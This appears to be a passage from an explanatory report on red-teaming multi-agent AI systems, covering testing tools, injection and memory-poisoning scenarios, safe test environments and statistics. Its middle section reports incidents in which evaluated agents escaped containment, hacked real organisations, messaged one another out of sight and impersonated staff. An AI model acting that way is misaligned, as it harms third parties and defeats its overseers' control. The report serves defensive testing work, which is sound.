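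Involving a person doesn't necessarily help, either. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a team that gave its AI system only the original task. The system did no better than fully automatic teams. The paper concludes that those teams are "only as good as their domain knowledge". An employee of the retailer who just starts the tool therefore adds little, but might add a lot by explaining how refunds work.

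### What PyRIT can't see

PyRIT, a free toolkit from Microsoft, sends hostile prompts in bulk, adapts them over several turns, and logs and scores the replies. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) found that it does all this well. But PyRIT evaluates an agent only by its replies. It can't detect tool calls, doesn't track the agent's internal state, and attacks only one target at a time. It can hold long conversations but has no built-in drift detection.

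If the reception agent answered a hostile email with a polite refusal while the payment agent sent $400, PyRIT on its own would record that the defence had worked. The retailer's programmers could connect PyRIT to the trace and the payment ledger, but they would have to know which records to compare.

A test's name can also suggest that it covers more than it does. The alliance's sample test for memory poisoning gives the model a false claim that an administrator once granted it some permission, then scores whether the model refuses to act on it. It doesn't test whether an email could get that claim into the shared memory, or whether the supervisor would retrieve it a month later.

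The alliance regards PyRIT as an aid to human testers, since an expert still has to choose the goals, select the models that attack and score, and investigate the results. It found the toolkit hard for beginners to use, partly because many models refuse to write attacks and users have to find one that will.

### A newer tool for several agents

At least one other tool closes some of these gaps. Dreadnode's user guide *Multi-Agent Red Teaming* describes a method called ATLAS, which can put hostile text in the first agent's input, a tool's output or a message between agents. It first probes the system's defences, such as how readily one agent accepts work from another, then favours the kinds of attack that work. If an agent agrees to a harmful request but no tool runs, ATLAS tries again through a message to another agent.

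ATLAS counts an attack only if a dangerous tool call happens, so it would detect the $400 payment that PyRIT missed. For some tools it also checks the details of the call. By default, it treats a money transfer as evidence of an attack if the receiving account is outside the organisation. That rule makes sense for a company's internal finances, but every legitimate refund goes to an outside account, so it would also flag the $40 refund for the cracked kettle. The operator can replace it with a rule that compares the payment with the item's price and the customer's refunds that month, but someone still has to know to compare those things.

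The operator also has to supply the objectives and connect ATLAS to the system. The connection must accept hostile text at chosen points and return the tool calls, so building it takes much of the architectural knowledge that the tool might seem to replace. ATLAS includes memory poisoning among its attack categories, but the guide describes no testing across sessions or days. The gaps around multi-agent attacks and tool calls have therefore narrowed, but the gap around long runs seems to remain. The guide is a vendor's account of its own product and includes no test results, so it is evidence of what ATLAS can attempt but not of how often it succeeds.

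### Which work still needs a person

The first two rows below rest mainly on measurements, and the other four are largely inference from the tools and experiments described so far.

| Skill | How far software goes | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Writing adversarial prompts | Mostly automated: it writes, varies, repeats and replays attacks | Invents new kinds of attack and checks doubtful grades |
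| Conventional application security | Largely automated: it finds and exploits many flaws | Sets the scope and weeds out false findings |
| Architecture of agents, tools and memory | Assisted: it tries many routes through a system it can access | Identifies who can write to each source and connects the tool |
| Distributed systems | Assisted: it causes faults and varies their timing | Decides which faults are realistic and what should happen after each |
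| Attacks that unfold over time | Assisted: it restores snapshots, advances the clock and looks for markers | Chooses the conditions to try and when to stop |
| Business and domain judgement | Led by people: it checks every invariant after every run | Writes the invariants and judges the harm |

An ordinary program, without a language model, can automate the tests for distributed-system faults and will control the timing far better than a person could. MAStrike goes further by identifying which agents an attacker should control together, but someone has to give it a forbidden action to aim for. The memory experiments show that a program can plant a note and open a later session, but choosing December as the trigger required some idea of when refunds surge.

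Business judgement may also become easier to automate. CRAFT did better against the airline's agent when it analysed the airline's policy, and a model given the retailer's policy and a year of complaints might well suggest some of the invariants. It would probably miss rules that only the clerks know, unless someone interviewed them.

Better models won't remove all of this work, because some of it involves making decisions. A model might estimate how many honest customers a strict household limit would block and how much fraud a looser one would allow. The retailer would still have to decide how much money it is willing to lose to avoid turning those customers away, and the red team needs that answer to judge whether an attack succeeded.

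## What does it take to run the tests safely and estimate what they missed?

An automated attacker can send the refund service thousands of emails overnight, and the service may respond to some of them by paying people. If the test copy is still connected to the retailer's bank or mailbox, those payments and replies are real. Building a copy that can't affect anyone outside the test is a separate skill, and some of the best-resourced AI companies got it wrong in 2026.

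### Tests that reached real organisations

The most serious case happened at OpenAI in July 2026, during cybersecurity evaluations in which models try to break into practice software. The models being tested had fewer safeguards than the versions customers use. The agents got around the controls that should have kept them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. METR (2026), an independent evaluator that investigated the case with Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents had been communicating with one another when they should have been isolated.

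OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. They repaired the affected service and resumed the evaluations, but by 8 July the agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked for an independent review of only the events between 7 and 13 July, so the investigation doesn't settle why the warnings failed.

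Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, which found six in which a model had got into the systems of a real organisation, affecting a total of three organisations. The models could reach these systems because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environment, had left the models with internet access. Anthropic's prompt told them they had no access, and it set no limits on where they could look for the hidden information they had to find.

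In one exercise, the invented target company had the same name as a real website. Irregular usually checks for such matches, but it acknowledges in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it missed a little-known domain.

The three models behaved differently when they found signs that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the system as real in all four of its runs and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. An internal research model stopped, but only after it had broken in. Anthropic sees some hope in the newest model behaving best, but says three incidents are too few to establish a pattern. Testers shouldn't rely on an agent to notice that it has left the test.

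Meta disclosed a case as well. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) reports that Irregular also ran the environment in that case and in a separate OpenAI incident that came to light in August. Three developers had therefore relied on one contractor's environments, so developers who hire a specialist still need to check its work.

In a more recent case involving Google's models, an outside company, Trajectory Labs, ran the test. In October 2026, it told agents never to give up and gave them the impossible task of finding the official answers to problems that don't exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI. On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's real website, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*. In three hours they sent 36,411 requests to a decoy on the site and 487 messages to Epoch AI's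 staff, some under the names of real employees.

Trajectory Labs found out by reading the transcripts and told Epoch AI the next morning. The two organisations moved the test to a copy of the website, but two days later some agents reached the live site again. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* says the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI hasn't verified this.

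Agents can also cause trouble without getting past any barrier. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access and turned off some safety filters. Its technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), reports 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. The agents' attempts against real people and organisations failed, and AISI knows of no harm. As EDRM emphasises, no model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment where its programs run. Because AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, it needed limits on what the agents could do online rather than better isolation.

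### Building the test copy

A red team can also use the map of sources and tools to find what its test environment shares with the outside world. The refund service uses a bank, a rented email tool, the couriers' system and a company that hosts the models. The team can replace the first three with stand-ins that record every call and do nothing else. The agents can't run without the models, so the network should allow the connection to the model host and block all others.

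The team then needs to test the isolation by trying, from every part of the copy, to contact an outside machine that the team owns. Every attempt should fail. Anthropic thinks careful checks like these would have revealed its problem sooner. The team should repeat the checks after every change, because OpenAI's repaired service stayed secure for only a short time. OpenAI is now building its networks so that an agent that takes over one service can't reach the internet through that service alone.

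When copying a system, testers can easily forget to replace its passwords and keys. If the copy contains the retailer's real bank key, a single gap in the network could let an agent make real payments. Dummy credentials remove this danger because they work only inside the copy. Any attempt to use one elsewhere also shows that something has got out. Customers' names and addresses need replacing too. Real emails may also contain text from actual attackers, whose effects the red team could mistake for those of its own attack.

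The team also needs a written scope that lists the systems it may test, who owns each one and who gave permission. The retailer can authorise attacks on its own agents but not on its email supplier. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*, Trajectory Labs admits that it started without Epoch AI's permission, and it now recommends strict isolation even for tests that aren't about cybersecurity. That advice applies to the refund service, whose agents aren't instructed to hack anything.

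An attacking agent also needs to be told the scope. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had said which systems were off limits. This is a guess, and a model may ignore an instruction, so the network also has to block access to those systems.

The scope should also specify when the agent may give up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Trajectory Labs' task was impossible by design. If a payment tool is secure, an attacker that has to get $400 out of it also has an impossible task. The attacker needs a limit on its steps, and it should be able to report failure without losing marks for stopping.

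A person or program also has to watch the test while it runs. OpenAI has software that monitors its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these evaluations. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Trajectory Labs read its transcripts only afterwards, and Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April but came to light in July.

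Monitoring a test helps only if someone can stop it. OpenAI is writing clearer rules about who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. After the most severe alerts, its staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That is a big improvement on having no deadline, but at the average rate Epoch AI recorded, agents would send about 6,000 requests in that time. OpenAI ultimately wants severe alerts to trigger an automatic shutdown. The retailer could do this now for a few unmistakable events, such as any attempt to contact an unlisted address, and have a person investigate afterwards.

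The stop procedure should cover what to do if a test reaches an outside organisation. The team needs to preserve the logs and contact the organisation straight away, without assuming that it already knows. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's case, the two that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything.

Leaving a model's normal safeguards on can make a test safer, but it can't replace isolation. OpenAI later found that its agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, and Anthropic says that its usual safeguards would have blocked what its models did. The retailer will normally want these safeguards on anyway, because it is testing the service that customers use. But TecnoAndroid reports that Trajectory Labs' agents targeted Epoch AI even with the model's built-in protections on.

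### When the attack tool is the weak point

The red team's own software needs containment too. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) examined 12 popular open-source security-testing agents, assuming that the system under test belonged to an adversary who wanted to attack the tester in return. The adversary knew nothing about the tester or the agent, and could only change what the agent found on the system.

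In 10 of the 12 tools, this was enough to take over the tester's own computer. Three of the ten had no sandbox, so anything the agent ran was already running on that computer. The other seven had one, but poor separation between the tools' parts and excessive permissions let the attack spread to the computer. The researchers used the default settings with any optional protections turned on, so users who leave those protections off may well be worse off. They found no reliable way to reach the computer through the other two tools, STRIX and Artemis. All the researchers work for the security company Cracken, but the faults they describe are ordinary enough that this is little reason to doubt the findings.

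The refund service's replies may contain hostile text that another tester planted, and an attacking agent reads those replies just as the reception agent reads emails. Pasquini and colleagues advise designers to assume the model will behave maliciously and to limit the damage it can do. For the retailer, this means running the attack tool on a separate machine that holds no staff passwords or reports of earlier findings, and giving it a model account with a low spending limit.

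### How many runs are enough?

Once the environment is safe, the team can repeat an attack freely, which is usually necessary. If an attack works 5% of the time, one run will miss it 95% of the time, and 25 independent runs will all miss it about 28% of the time (0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28).

The same calculation shows which success rates a series of failures can rule out. Suppose an attack fails in all 60 runs. If its true success rate were 5%, this would happen only 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6% of the time. The 95% upper limit is the success rate at which 60 straight failures would have a 5% chance, which is about 4.9%. When no run succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of runs approximates this limit. Sixty runs give 3/60 = 5%, and lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 runs, all of them failures.

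This limit applies only to one attack, in one wording, on one version of the service, from one starting state. It also requires independent runs. If the shared memory carries over between runs, a supervisor that refuses the first claim may save a note about it and refuse the other 59 because of that note. Restoring the same snapshot before every run prevents this.

The right number of runs depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. Suppose a dishonest customer could send 100 hostile emails before anyone noticed, and the retailer wants at most a 10% chance that any of them works. Each email could then succeed at most about 0.1% of the time, and the team would need over 2,800 runs without a success to establish this with 95% confidence. The team would have to repeat these runs after every change to the model or its instructions, whereas a payment limit in code takes much less work to check.

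### New attacks and repeated attempts

An early government experiment showed how much new attacks and repeated attempts can change a result. In January 2025, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* described tests of agents running on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments from ETH Zurich in which an agent encounters an indirect prompt injection while doing an ordinary task.

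The strongest attack that came with AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and red teamers from the UK's AISI then developed new attacks for this model. They wrote the attacks using some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on others they had set aside, which guards against attacks that work only on the tasks used to write them. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, which cover travel, banking and the messaging service Slack.

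CAISI also looked separately at five things an attacker might make the agent do, from sending a harmless email to deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom. A single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

The second figure is lower than it would be if every case were equally vulnerable. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would practically always succeed. Even with a 5% chance per attempt, at least one would succeed 72% of the time. This attack therefore probably hardly ever works on the fifth of cases where all 25 attempts failed. In those cases, a tester would learn more from trying a different attack than from repeating the same one. The average also combines very different levels of harm, so CAISI recommends looking at each goal separately. A low success rate for stealing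 all of a user's files can matter more than a high one for sending a harmless email.

Newer models have long since replaced the one in this test, so the rates don't describe current models, but the lesson about retesting still applies. CAISI found in the later injection competition that more capable models weren't always harder to hijack, so the retailer can't assume that a model upgrade has fixed an old problem.

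### Measuring the team with planted faults

Repeated runs show how reliably a known attack works, but they give no information about attacks that nobody tried. One way to estimate how much a team misses is to have someone outside the team plant faults in the test copy, then count how many the team finds. The outsider keeps a sealed list of the faults and removes them all at the end.

With invented figures, suppose the retailer plants five faults for each of the four skills:

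| Skill | Example of a planted fault | Found, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The orders agent's account can change order records as well as read them | 5 |
| Distributed systems | The payment tool ignores the number that identifies a repeated refund | 4 |
| Attacks over time | Condensing the memory removes the source of each note | 1 |
| Business judgement | One order can receive both a refund and a replacement | 2 |

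The team found 12 of the 20 planted faults, or 60%. If it also found 15 genuine weaknesses, and finds genuine ones at the same rate, there should be about 15/0.6 = 25 in total. A sample of 20 gives only a rough estimate of the rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 81%, so the total could be from about 19 to 42.

The breakdown by skill is probably more useful than the total. This team needs someone who can test attacks over time much more than it needs another permissions expert. If several companies published such results along with their testers' backgrounds, they would start to provide the evidence that published lists of skills lack.

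Planted faults tend to be familiar and fairly easy to find, because the person who plants them has to think of them first. A team that finds 60% of them may find a much smaller share of the real weaknesses, in which case the estimated total will be too low.

### Comparing two teams

The retailer can also have two teams test the same version of the service separately and compare their findings. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones are in a second catch.

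Suppose the first team finds 12 weaknesses, the second finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. The second team found 4 of the first team's 12, or a third. If it finds a third of all weaknesses, its 10 findings are a third of the total, so the estimated total is

12 × 10 / 4 = 30.

Together the teams know of 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 weaknesses, which suggests that about 12 remain.

This works only if the second team is no more likely to find the weaknesses the first team found than the ones it missed. In practice, teams share habits. Both may begin with customers' emails, use the same attack tool and stop after a week. They then find many of the same weaknesses, and the overlap makes it seem that few are left to find.

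Suppose the service has 40 weaknesses, 20 of which appear only after several weeks, and neither team tests for that long. If the teams independently find 12 and 10 of the other 20, about 6 will be on both lists. The estimate is then 12 × 10 / 6 = 20, half the true number. Together the teams have found 16 weaknesses and think about 4 remain, when there are 24. A third team that also stopped testing too early would miss the same 20 weaknesses and make the retailer more confident in the wrong number.

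Teams with different backgrounds help, but they shouldn't divide the work. If one team tests only emails and the other only the shared memory, they may have just one finding in common, and the formula gives an estimate of 120. If they have none in common, the formula can't give an estimate.

The teams also have to agree on what counts as the same weakness. If one reports that a delivery note can raise a payment and the other reports that an email can, both may have found the payment tool's missing limit. Counting the two reports as a match raises the overlap from 4 to 5 and lowers the estimate from 30 to 24. The method is rough when one judgement can change the result this much, as it can with numbers this small. It is better for deciding whether to continue testing than for telling the board how many weaknesses remain.

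### A finding that an engineer can reproduce

Someone now has to fix the weaknesses. A tester who reports only that "the supervisor can be tricked into overpaying" leaves the engineer to rediscover the attack, and the engineer may try it twice, see it fail and close the report. A finding about the courier's delivery note might look like this:

| Part of the report | What the tester records |
|---|---|
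| Starting state | The saved snapshot, the versions of the models, instructions and tools, the simulated date, and order 4417 for a $40 kettle with one altered delivery note |
| Trace | The path of the altered text from the order record through the orders agent's report to the supervisor's approval of $400, and the matching entry in the payment ledger |
| Success rate | 7 of 60 runs from the same snapshot, or 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 23% |
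| Consequence | A loss of $360 on this claim, with no upper limit, because the payment tool accepts any amount |
| Retest | The attack repeated after the repair, with new wordings as well as the original |

The hostile text belongs in a separate file that few people can open, because only the engineer who reproduces the attack needs the exact words. Most readers of the report only need to know what the text did.

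The tester and the head of refunds should describe the consequence together. A courier who plants the note gains nothing unless a customer is part of the scheme, so this attack is less likely than a dishonest email. But because the payment has no upper limit, one success could cost more than a year of false claims about kettles.

The report also needs a named recipient with the authority to stop the service or order a repair. At OpenAI, one team saw the warning signs in May, but the people who could have acted on them in early July didn't know what those signs meant.

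Retests often use too few runs. If an attack worked 12% of the time and the repair did nothing, ten attempts would still all fail about 28% of the time, so an engineer who stopped at ten could easily conclude that the repair had worked. With sixty attempts, the chance that all would fail is less than one in a thousand.

Even 60 failed attacks may only show that the model now resists one particular wording, so the retest includes new wordings. If the repair is a limit in the payment tool, the engineer can also bypass the agents and send the tool a request to refund $400 for a $40 kettle, which it should reject every time. Finally, the engineer should run some ordinary claims, because a payment tool that rejects every refund would pass all the attack tests.
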